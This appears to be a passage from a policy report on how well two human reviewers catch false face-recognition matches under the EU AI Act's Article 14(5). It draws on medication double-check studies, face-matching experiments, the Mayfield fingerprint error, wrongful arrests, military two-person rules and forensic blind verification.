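Hospitals have used double-checks for decades, usually by having two nurses confirm the patient, drug and dose before giving a high-risk medicine. This practice shows what happens to a two-person requirement after years of daily use, but it is not evidence about automation bias, because the nurses are mostly checking other people's work rather than a computer's.

The evidence that double-checking works is thin. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed thirteen studies. Only two were randomised trials in real hospitals, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical errors. Another was a randomised trial in a simulator, and ten were observational. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked double-checking to fewer errors. None of the thirteen showed a difference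 in harm to patients, according to PSNet's summary of the review.

One early comparison did find fewer errors with two nurses (2.12 per 1,000 medicines) than with one (2.98), as reported in the background to a survey, *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. The 29% reduction amounts to less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that it mattered clinically.

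Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, help to explain why the benefit is so small. The researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. Where the rules required a double-check, the nurses nearly always did one, but it was rarely independent. Usually it was "primed", meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the answer. For example, a nurse might hold up a syringe and say "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" instead of asking a colleague to read the amount. The researchers found that errors were no less frequent and no less serious with primed checks than with a check by a single nurse.

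Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If double-checking prevents 0.86 errors per 1,000 medicines, as in the early comparison, hospitals spend about 120 hours on checks for each error they prevent. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different hospitals, and the extra time is probably lower because a single nurse's check takes time too.

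When nurses double-checked without being required to, errors were less likely and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2020). One explanation is that nurses who choose to ask for a second opinion have a particular doubt, whereas a compulsory check becomes routine. But these nurses may also have been more careful in general, and an observational study cannot easily separate the two explanations. If the first is right, requiring two people to check every match could make the second check less effective than reserving it for doubtful matches.

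Simulations show in detail how a check can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that staff had made before the double-check and could still have caught, but they caught none. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error and passed it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise in which hospital staff looked for planted hazards, participants typically performed only one of the seven parts of a double-check. Emergencies and exercises are unusual conditions, but a live face alert can also involve time pressure.

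*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30%. A second nurse may notice a missed dose more easily than a plausible but wrong one. A false face match is more like the wrong dose, because the software selects candidates for looking similar.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit organisation, accepts that good studies are lacking but argues that hospitals should still use independent double-checks judiciously. This is a fair reading of the evidence, because most hospital studies tested whatever nurses happened to do, which was often not an independent check. They therefore show little about how well independent checks would work, but they do suggest that requiring two people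 is not enough to make a check independent.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of what helps and hinders the practice, warns that a documented double-check is not necessarily independent. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that the risk is low. A control room at night could have the same problems.

### Working apart or together

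McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. They had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs that checked independently were more accurate than pairs that checked together. Deliberate interruptions had no measurable effect.

The participants were also more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine several. Comparing two faces takes more than matching, because two photographs of the same person, unlike two matching train numbers, are never identical. The reviewer has to judge whether a difference comes from the lighting, the camera angle or a different person. The participants checked train routes rather than suggestions from an AI system, so the experiment supports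 separate checks in general but doesn't measure how well they counter automation bias.

There is less evidence from other industries than their reputation for safety suggests. *Double checking the administration of medicines*, by Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, cites aviation as a field in which double-checks and checklists have significantly reduced errors. But when McMullan, Urwin and colleagues searched for quantitative studies of two-person checks outside healthcare, they found only nine, most of them of fair quality. Two were on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing and four on proofreading. Flying has become very safe for many reasons, and it is difficult to tell how much a second person's checks have contributed.

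### When a second reviewer is worth having

The experiments support having reviewers work separately and answer for their own decisions. For face matches, the second reviewer should ideally see the two pictures without the first reviewer's answer, and record a judgement before the reviewers discuss the case. Hiding the software's score and ranking until then could also help. None of the experiments above tested this, but it follows from the arithmetic, since anything that misleads both reviewers raises r. Giving the second reviewer separate evidence, such as another frame from the footage or a more recent photograph of the candidate, would reduce the correlation further.

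Individual feedback is harder to provide in practice than in a laboratory. A shop that bans a customer may never find out whether the match was right, and nobody may look again at a match that reviewers reject. The deployer can instead mix in test cases with known answers, much as the Spanish supervisory agency suggests for detecting overreliance in general. Suppose each reviewer sees twenty planted false matches over a month, and the deployer retrains anyone who confirms five or more. This would identify about 76% of reviewers who wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, and only about 4% of those who wrongly confirm 10%.

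If both reviewers see the same test cases, the deployer can also measure how independent they are. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 out of 100 planted false matches, and 20 of those are confirmed by both. Independent reviewers would both confirm only about nine, so the correlation is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.5. The second reviewer stops only a third of the first one's mistakes. The deployer could not learn this from a log of real matches, because two confirmations look the same whether the match is true or false.

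Test cases have to be hard to recognise as tests, and they use up reviewers' time. They should also include true matches, because a reviewer could otherwise score perfectly by rejecting everything. In the search for a missing child, such a reviewer would reject every correct sighting, and losing one may be far worse than approaching the wrong family. At the illustrative rates above, even two independent and conscientious reviewers would together discard more than a quarter of the correct sightings.

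## How well do people check face matches?

Psychologists have also tested how well people compare strangers' faces, both without help and after a computer or another person has suggested an answer.

### Error rates for strangers' faces

Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but find it much harder to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. Researchers usually test this by showing people two photographs side by side. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses clear pictures taken minutes apart, people judge 81% of the pairs correctly on average (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*), compared with 50% for guessing.

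Other tests give somewhat different figures. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) puts typical error rates at 10% to 20% in ideal conditions, even among professionals. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) puts the average person's error rate at 20% to 30%. People make more mistakes when the pictures are blurred or old, when the faces are of a different race from their own, and when they have to hurry.

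Comparing faces for a living does not seem to make people much better at it by itself. In 2014 the psychologist David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. Officers with long service did no better than new ones, and the group as a whole did no better than students.

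Candidate lists are even harder to check, because the software fills them with people who look like the person in the probe image. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people made errors in over half of their searches for adults and over 60% of those for children. Facial examiners, who are specialists with long training, do better. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), they still make errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches, even with better pictures than most security cameras provide.

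Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, report that training lasting hours or days improves performance by around 6% or not at all. Individuals differ far more than that, scoring between 57.5% and 98.8% on their first attempt at Carragher and Hancock's own test. A deployer would therefore probably gain more by testing applicants and choosing the best than by sending everyone on a short course. Article 14(5) requires both competence and training, and a certificate from a two-day course is weak evidence of competence.

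Many people who run face searches have not been trained to do so. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government audit in which only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Good software now compares clear photographs better than most people do. Reviewers would often raise their average score by always following it, so some deference is reasonable. But a high average score is a poor measure of how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

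### How a proposed answer sways people

Howard and colleagues tested whether someone else's answer changes what people see when they compare faces. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with twelve difficult pairs of faces and two easy pairs of celebrities, and excluded the 33 volunteers who got the celebrity pairs wrong.

One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. In fact, the researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made two versions of the booklet, so that each pair was labelled "same person" for about half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest.

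| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels had about the same effect whether they were attributed to a computer or a human. Switching the label from "different people" to "same person" raised wrong matches by 8.7 percentage points for computer labels and 8.3 points for human labels. Yet 18% of the volunteers said they did not trust other people to identify a person, compared with 8% for computers. People's stated trust in a colleague may therefore be a poor guide to how much that colleague influences them.

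Howard and colleagues found that labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before they answered "same". Volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well with and without labels, so the study found no sign that labels distract people from the faces, which earlier researchers had suspected. If that is right, reviewers are already looking at the faces, and telling them to look harder will not remove the effect.

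An algorithm's label influences reviewers more when less of a face is visible. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the experiment with a digital mask over the lower half of one face. With masks, reviewers wrongly matched 13% of pairs showing different people when the label was "different people" and 33% when it was "same person". Without masks, the figures were 16% and 21%. Blurred security footage also hides much of a face, so it may leave reviewers similarly open to suggestion. In a second experiment, with 497 people, telling reviewers how often the algorithm was right made them aware of possible errors, which offset the extra influence created by the masks.

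### Accuracy when the system is wrong

The labels in those experiments were wrong half the time, a much higher error rate than that of real software. Hua and colleagues gave 129 people a simulated system that was right on 92.3% of face pairs, and told them its accuracy. Participants saw each of 78 pairs for two, five or ten seconds and gave their own answer. The researchers then showed them the system's answer and let them change theirs.

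The system raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by copying all its answers. Based on the published totals, they rejected about one in six of its correct answers and caught few of its wrong ones.

The system gave each participant six wrong answers, 774 in all. In 138 of these cases (18%), a participant who had been right switched to the system's wrong answer. Accuracy on these pairs fell by between 31% and 45% of its initial level, depending on how long people had seen the faces. These figures imply that participants were right about roughly 45% of these pairs before seeing the system's answer and about 27% afterwards. Participants switched to the wrong answer in 33% of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, and in 6.7% of cases where they had called it definite.

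These numbers come from unusually hard cases, because the researchers chose the pairs that real face recognition software had found most difficult. Six pairs per participant is a small sample. Only three of the six were false matches, and in the other three the system failed to recognise that both photographs showed the same person. The photographs were also gone before the system's answer appeared, so participants could not look again, as a reviewer of a real match could.

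For two-person verification, it still matters when reviewers see the software's result. A common proposal is to have them record a judgement before they see it, then let them revise that judgement afterwards. Hua's participants did this, and many abandoned a correct answer. A deployer could avoid the problem by counting each reviewer's first answer as their vote.

Kokje and colleagues told 94 people that face-matching software was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, though its real accuracy was always about 93%. People did much worse on the pairs that the software got wrong, and the drop was larger when they were told it was 95% accurate than when they were told 70% or given no figure. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to state how accurate their systems are. Deployers need this information, but showing reviewers a high figure next to every match could make them less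 likely to notice the software's mistakes.

### Similarity scores and criminal records

A system may give reviewers a similarity score instead of a verdict. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to act as facial examiners and compare a real picture of a robber with three candidates, all of them presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

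Higher scores made the faces look more similar to participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the candidate with a score of 98 an average similarity rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for the one scored 90 and 3.20 for the one scored 84. But the scores did not change whom participants identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest, almost exactly the even split expected by chance.

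This null result counts against the idea that any number on the screen will sway reviewers. With 110 people, the margin of error on each share is about nine percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect but probably not a large one. The result may also depend on the scores used, because all three were high and a participant could reasonably have read 84 as a strong match too.

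The same people did a second task, in which biographical details replaced the scores. One candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes before, another had supposedly been in prison when this crime took place, and the third had supposedly served in the US Coast Guard. These details were also assigned at random. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the supposed repeat offender, 26.2% the man said to have been in prison and 22.6% the supposed Coast Guard veteran. The details affected similarity ratings less than the scores did, but they clearly affected identifications.

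A story about a person might be more persuasive than a number. The race of the faces could also have made participants rely more on the biographies, because people find faces of another race harder to compare. Most participants were White, and the faces were all White in the task with scores and all Black in the task with biographies. Each participant also did only one search of each kind, and most failed an attention check at the end.

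Howard's labels did change people's decisions, perhaps because "same person" is already an answer, whereas a reviewer who sees a score of 98 still has to decide whether it means a match. An earlier experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe fits this explanation. In it, verdicts biased people's responses more than similarity ratings did, though overall accuracy did not differ.

The biographical details may be the more serious concern for two-person verification. A shop's watchlist consists of people the shop suspects or has banned, and custody photographs show people the police have arrested. Both reviewers may know this before they look at the face. Hiding the details on the screen would help only if the reviewers did not know what kind of list the software was searching.

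Researchers disagree about how to display a candidate list. Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing one candidate at a time, as experts advise for eyewitness line-ups, so that reviewers don't just pick the most similar face. Naser and colleagues tested 180 untrained people on a copy of SARI, an Italian police system that returns 50 candidates in order of similarity. When the right person was not on the list, participants wrongly picked somebody less often if they saw several faces at once. But participants had to memorise the target's face first, which detectives do not have to do, so neither layout is clearly better for police work.

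### If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer

In Howard's study, the volunteers who believed that a human had labelled the faces were in much the same position as a second reviewer who knows a colleague's verdict. At Howard's rates, a second reviewer given 100 false matches would wrongly confirm 19 without a label and 25 after being told "same person". Given 100 true matches, the reviewer would confirm 70 without the label and 72 with it. Knowing the colleague's answer would therefore lead the reviewer to confirm six more false matches and only two more true ones.

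The difference between 19% and 25% is less certain than the overall effect of the labels. The researchers tested "same person" labels against "different people" labels rather than against unlabelled faces, and the margins of error of the two figures overlap slightly. The influence could be stronger in practice, because the volunteers knew nothing about the person who had supposedly labelled the faces, while a guard whose manager has correctly confirmed two hundred matches has more reason to agree.

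Reviewers see a match only because the software has proposed it, so both start from the suggestion "same person" even if nobody shows them a score. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second would therefore not recreate the conditions of Howard's unlabelled group. Howard and colleagues did not test the effect of adding a human's label to a computer's.

Stewart and Kukucka propose weakening the software's suggestion by adding faces of people who cannot be the culprit, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. If reviewers know that a third of the faces they see were added this way, a face's presence on the screen is weaker evidence that it belongs to the culprit. The added faces could also serve as the test cases described earlier.

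### Two people, or one person three times

Two people can discuss a pair of faces and agree on one answer, or they can answer separately and let someone else combine the results. Both methods beat the average individual. Howard and colleagues describe an experiment by Dowsett and Burton in which people improved when they worked in pairs. However, the pairs did no better than their stronger member, or fell short of what two people with unrelated errors should achieve. Carragher and Hancock report that other researchers found similar gains by averaging the answers of people who never spoke to each other. Discussion therefore seems to add little beyond the second answer. In the rail experiment described earlier, pairs who checked separately were more accurate.

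Carragher and Hancock also tested whether the second answer has to come from a different person. In their first experiment, 113 people judged the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". The researchers then averaged either one person's repeated answers or the answers of different people.

| Answers used | All pairs correct | Same-person pairs correct | Different-person pairs correct |
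|---|---|---|---|
| One person, first attempt | 81.8% | 85.0% | 78.7% |
| One person, average of three attempts | 84.0% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Average of two people | 84.9% | 89.9% | 80.0% |
| Average of three people | 88.5% | 95.2% | 81.7% |

People are surprisingly inconsistent when they judge the same faces again. Over the three attempts, they changed their minds about 36% of the different-person pairs, so repeating the task evens out some careless mistakes. A second reviewer helps partly in the same way, but using different people improved the results more than having one person repeat the task, because different people's mistakes overlapped less. Article 14(5) requires two people in any case, so a deployer could not comply by asking one person to check twice.

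On different-person pairs, which test for false matches, a second person raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. The true benefit is probably larger, because participants became readier to answer "same" as the session went on, and the averages for two people included answers from the second round. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 78.7% in the first round to 69.5% in the third. In another experiment, 83 people did the rounds a week apart and drifted less, and a second person raised accuracy on these pairs from 77.3% to 81.5%. Deployers may see similar drift, with reviewers confirming more false matches near the end of a long shift than at the start.

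Article 14(5) requires both people to confirm a match, rather than averaging their answers. If each person wrongly accepts 21% of different-person pairs, both will accept between about 4.5% and 21% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of about 0.54 between different people's answers, but this cannot be used in the earlier formula for shared mistakes, because two people who were always right would also give highly correlated answers.

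There is good reason to expect people to make many of the same mistakes, as in the earlier example of close lookalikes. In *Understanding face matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2022), 71 students judged faces and rated their similarity. Among pairs showing different people, the students most often mistook the ones that looked most alike for the same person.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

A well-known failure of repeated human checking involved a fingerprint. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators and sent a digital image to the FBI, whose computer returned a list of 20 candidates. The fourth candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file from his time in the US Army.

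An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner, an FBI retiree working for it under contract, verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison had been negative, but the FBI stood by its result and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A fourth examiner, appointed by the court to give an independent opinion, also confirmed the match on the same day that the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. By then Mayfield had spent two weeks in detention. The US government later apologised and paid him $2 million.

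A 2006 review by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the error happened partly because Mayfield's print looked unusually like the one on the bag. Such a resemblance is more likely when a computer has picked the print out of millions. The examiners also reasoned in a circle. After finding some real similarities, they went back to the blurred print and began to see further details that were in Mayfield's print but not in Daoud's. They relied on tiny features that the image was too poor to show reliably, and explained away differences that should have made them doubt the match.

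The inspector general also criticised the FBI for not properly re-examining the print after the Spanish objection. The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they first made the match, so it could not have caused the original error. They later learned that he had converted to Islam and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute, and the inspector general thought this probably made them less willing to reconsider.

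Under the FBI's procedure, the verifier and the later examiners knew that a colleague had already identified the print, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been. The court's outside expert made the same mistake, so bringing in an outsider was not enough by itself. The Spanish police had their own examiners, the original evidence and an investigation that gave them no reason to expect the print to belong to an American lawyer. The FBI's laboratory later introduced blind verification for some comparisons, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion.

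Experiments suggest that the Mayfield examiners were not unusually careless. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which fingerprint experts unknowingly re-examined prints from their own past cases. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgements. In another study, researchers shuffled the computer's candidate lists, and examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match.

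### Wrongful arrests after face searches

By June 2026, US police were known to have wrongly arrested 15 people after false face matches, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represents one of the 15. The true number is probably higher, since a suspect may never learn that a face search led the police to them. The figure doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed face searches.

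In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, now a client of the ACLU, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home in Fort Myers. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that a sheriff's employee had run grainy pictures from the restaurant through face recognition software, which returned Dillon as a 93% match. Such a score is not a probability, but Dillon's lawsuit, as quoted by Common Dreams, alleges that the investigating officer treated it as a "near-certain identification".

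A second person, a restaurant worker, did confirm the match by picking Dillon's photograph out of a line-up, and the police used this to obtain a warrant. As noted in the lawsuit, a false match tends to be someone who resembles the culprit. The witness then sees that lookalike among photographs of people who resemble the culprit less, and is likely to choose the same wrong man. The line-up was therefore not independent confirmation, because the software had already determined much of its result.

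Other evidence could have cleared Dillon. According to the ACLU, an employee had told the police that the culprit was a regular customer, and a search of number-plate cameras had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant around the time of the crime. The police mentioned neither fact when they applied for the warrant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Several other people have sued:

- US Marshals arrested a woman named Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025, at gunpoint, while she was looking after four young children. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), she is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective.
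- A casino's cameras in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a "100 percent match" for another man. A police officer then held him for 12 hours, as Futurism reports.
- Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

Kentucky is not among the ten states on the ACLU's list from June, so Osorio's case probably brings the known total to at least 16.

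In these cases, a second look at the face might not have been enough. Two careful reviewers could have agreed that Dillon resembled the man in the footage, because he presumably did. Checking where he and his car had been would have been a better test.

### Police rules on checking a match

Some police forces already require a second reviewer. Under Detroit's 2019 policy, a second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the analyst before a detective receives a candidate's name. Even then, the match is only a lead that the detective has to investigate.

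Despite this rule, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking in February 2023. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the footage was not visibly pregnant. As in Dillon's case, a face search had produced her name and the victim had then picked her out of a photo line-up. Prosecutors dropped the charges a month later. One case does not show that second reviews are useless, since the people they save from arrest never appear in the news. It would help to know how often Detroit's second examiners reject a match the first accepted, but such figures are hard to find for any police force.

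In 2024, Detroit added a different safeguard when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false face match. Under the settlement, police may not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need separate evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

A federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view in November 2026, when he allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to proceed. He wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling is an early one, and the detective denies wrongdoing. According to the lawsuit, his department already had a policy that face matches could be used only as leads, not to establish a suspect's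 identity.

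## How do the EU and military rules compare?

Article 14(5) and the American nuclear rules both prevent one person from acting alone, but they guard against different dangers and organise the two people's work differently. The manual artillery procedure, in which two soldiers plot the same target on separate charts, is closer to what the EU requires.

| Feature | Article 14(5) | US nuclear two-person rule | Manual artillery checks |
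|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A machine's false match | A rogue insider or a colleague's mistake | A soldier's miscalculation |
| What the two people confirm | Who somebody is | That an order is authentic or work follows procedure | Where to point the gun |
| Together or separately | Separately | Together | Separately, then they compare results |
| Physical enforcement | Optional; the provider may build it in | Separated keys, double locks, coded locks on weapons | None |
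| Vetting | Competence, training and authority | Competence, plus continuous checks on reliability and loyalty | Gunnery training |
| Disagreement | No action on the match, though the deployer may ask a third person | The task stops, but other crews can still launch | The soldiers find the mistake before anyone fires |
| Exceptions | Police, migration, border control and asylum, if a law provides for it | Emergencies and specific written exceptions | Crews without a second means of checking |
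| Records | A log of who verified the match | Reports of violations, receipts when custody changes | A written record of the firing data |

### Watching each other or checking separately

The nuclear rule guards against sabotage by keeping a second mechanic beside the first, so that neither is alone with the missile. But working side by side makes honest mistakes harder to catch. Both mechanics read the same checklist, look at the same gauge and hear each other's remarks, so anything that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. In the rail experiment described earlier, pairs who worked together were less accurate than pairs who checked separately.

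Article 14(5) requires separate checks, which help find errors, but its text doesn't prevent two reviewers, even in different cities, from starting with the same similarity score and top-ranked candidate. Artillery soldiers have no proposed answer to defer to, though both still depend on one observer's report, much as two face reviewers depend on one blurred image.

The US armed forces also have an identification problem similar to face matching. Before a test with a dummy warhead, they must be sure that it is not a real one, although the two look alike by design. The Department of Defense requires them to combine three kinds of evidence: tamper-evident seals, built-in differences such as engraved markings, and radiation, measured as close to the test as practical. A wrongly recorded serial number would not affect the radiation reading. Two face reviewers who study the same pair of photographs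 have only one kind of evidence, so other footage would probably help them more than a third reviewer.

The rules also differ on personal reliability. The U.S. Air Force (2020) requires people who work with nuclear weapons to report unreliable colleagues to a superior immediately, and to report any medical or other problem that could affect their own work. Article 14(5) does not mention honesty or fitness for duty. Leaving out honesty makes sense if the danger is an honest mistake, since loyalty does not make a guard better at comparing faces. Vetting shop guards as strictly as missile officers would be excessive, but a reviewer who is too tired to compare faces should be able to hand over the work without a penalty.

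Military exceptions depend largely on the situation, such as an emergency that threatens a weapon, whereas the EU exemption depends on what an organisation uses the system for. If shopping centre guards were looking for a lost child and not acting for the police, they would have to wait for a second reviewer, however urgent the search. Lawmakers drafting an exemption could follow the military approach and limit it to emergencies.

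### Do the different purposes make the comparison misleading?

Article 14(5) requires two people to check a machine's identification for errors, while the military rule requires two officers to consent to a launch. The officers compare codes, which either match or don't, and their rule succeeds if nobody launches a missile without an order. Decades without an unauthorised launch are therefore no evidence that two people will notice a false biometric match, so they don't support the case for Article 14(5).

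Like the military rules for maintenance and artillery, the EU rule needs a second person who can recognise a mistake. The similarity is weak for launches. The Department of Defense expects each member of a pair to detect incorrect procedures, and Article 14(5) requires competence. However, a maintenance colleague can find an incorrect procedure by comparing the work with the manual, while no manual contains the right answer for a blurred face. Two trained reviewers can follow every instruction and both be wrong. Military practice can therefore suggest how to organise a second check, but only research on faces can indicate how many false matches it will stop.

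*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. These apply to soldiers as well as to face reviewers. Military vetting addresses self-control and intentions, and a missile crew knows enough to authenticate an order, though not to judge it. Under Article 14(5), either reviewer can withhold confirmation, which gives them considerable causal power. But they may have only two photographs and a score to judge by, and a second person cannot make up for missing information.

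### Blind verification

Forensic laboratories have done more than the EU or the armed forces to control what the second person knows. According to Gische's FBI presentation *The Madrid Fingerprint Error*, the bureau introduced blind verification after the Mayfield case, in which the second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion or identity, or what the case is about.

Before the Mayfield error, FBI examiners could choose their own verifiers. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick another without recording the refusal. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the new procedure. A supervisor picks a blind verifier from a different team, who is less likely to have overheard anything about the case. The verifier receives an unmarked photograph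 of the crime-scene print. The candidate's prints also arrive as photographs, because an image from the search software would reveal that a computer had proposed the match.

If the FBI laboratory sent only matches for blind verification, every verifier would know that the first examiner had found one. The laboratory therefore also sends some comparisons in which the first examiner excluded the candidate or could not decide. Examiners told the inspector general's staff that they could not guess the original conclusion. When a case rests on a single matched print, the FBI requires an ordinary verification as well as a blind one, so at least three people examine the print.

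Two-person verification can reveal the first reviewer's answer in the same way. If a shop's second reviewer receives only the matches that the first has confirmed, hiding the first answer on the screen achieves little, because the second reviewer can infer it. The shop could send the second reviewer every alert instead. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the first reviewer confirms about 23 of 59 alerts a day, so the second would have about 36 more to check, which would take just over half an hour at a minute each. Checking every alert would also reveal some true matches that the first reviewer had wrongly rejected.

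The case histories are only weak evidence for blind verification. In its original report on the Mayfield error, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General described an expert panel's view that knowledge of the first conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. But the inspector general found too little evidence that the verification procedure had contributed to the error, given how many experienced examiners had made the same match.

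In 2005, the criminologist Simon Cole found that more than one examiner had endorsed 12 of 22 known fingerprint misattributions (quoted in Halkides, 2023, *Circular Reasoning and Task-Irrelevant Information In The Mayfield Case*). This shows that verifiers can endorse errors, but not that they usually do, because an error that a verifier catches never becomes a known misattribution.

The FBI also re-examined 174 earlier identifications, each based on a single print from a computer search, and verified them blind. It confirmed all of them. If the re-examinations were reliable, the true error rate could be from zero to about 1.7%. People who compare strangers' faces make far more mistakes than that, so there are more errors for a blind second check to catch.

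The UK's Forensic Science Regulator recommends that whoever checks a critical finding should not know the first result or, where practicable, the first examiner's identity. Its 2020 guidance on cognitive bias also describes sequential unmasking, in which examiners record what they see in the crime-scene evidence before looking at the suspect's sample. A face reviewer could do this by noting the ear shape, scars and hairline in a security still before opening the candidate's photograph. Examiners may revise their notes later but must document any change. Itiel Dror and colleagues suggest that examiners also record their initial confidence, so that a major change to a confident finding can trigger a blind review.

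Thorough procedures are slow. A full double-blind face comparison takes half a day at a Danish identity centre, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*. The centre serves immigration authorities, so blind checks are evidently feasible in at least some of their cases, even though a law could exempt those authorities from Article 14(5).

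OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed US standard for comparing faces by eye, adjusts the second check to the stakes. It says verification is rare in quick comparisons, such as those at a checkpoint, and may happen when police look for leads, but should happen when a comparison will support testimony in court. Article 14(5) doesn't vary its requirement with the stakes and covers even a guard's quick decision, although the European Commission's non-binding summary of Article 14 mentions only "critical decisions".

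### What Article 14(5) could borrow

A provider could combine the launch crew's two-key rule with the laboratory's blind verification. The software would block every action, including automatic alerts to guards, until both reviewers had answered. Each reviewer would use a personal access card, because a colleague might know a password. The software would hide the similarity score and the other reviewer's answer from each reviewer until it had stored both first answers. Reviewers could then discuss a disagreement, but the software would record any change from "no" to "yes".

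Graded answers would reveal disagreements that a yes-or-no form hides. The Danish centre's analysts use a scale from −3 to +3, with 0 for an inconclusive comparison. If one reviewer answered +3 and the other +1, a yes-or-no form would record both as confirming the match. A deployer could set a tolerance, as artillery crews do, and look again at any match where the gap between the two answers exceeded it.

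The inspector general had wanted new examiners to review open disagreements from scratch, because one of the original examiners might talk the other into agreeing. The FBI still lets the original examiners discuss their disagreement, but it now documents every conflict and blind-verifies any identification that results. A deployer could adopt this compromise by giving disputed matches to a reviewer who doesn't know either person's answer.

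An artillery crew soon learns from its observer where a shell landed. Face reviewers rarely get such feedback, so a deployer would need test cases like those described earlier. The guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, proposes a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately gives wrong outputs so that the deployer can analyse how people respond. AESIA confines this mode to testing and training because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real error.

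That restriction has a drawback, since people who know they are in a training session may check more carefully than usual. The Forensic Science Regulator regards undeclared tests as the gold standard, but warns that they take a lot of time and are hard to disguise. Many laboratories mix declared and undeclared tests. An internal FBI review team proposed decoy prints for blind verification, with difficult non-matches in up to 10% of the packages. The FBI's laboratory found decoys too laborious to make, which is partly why it uses real non-matches.

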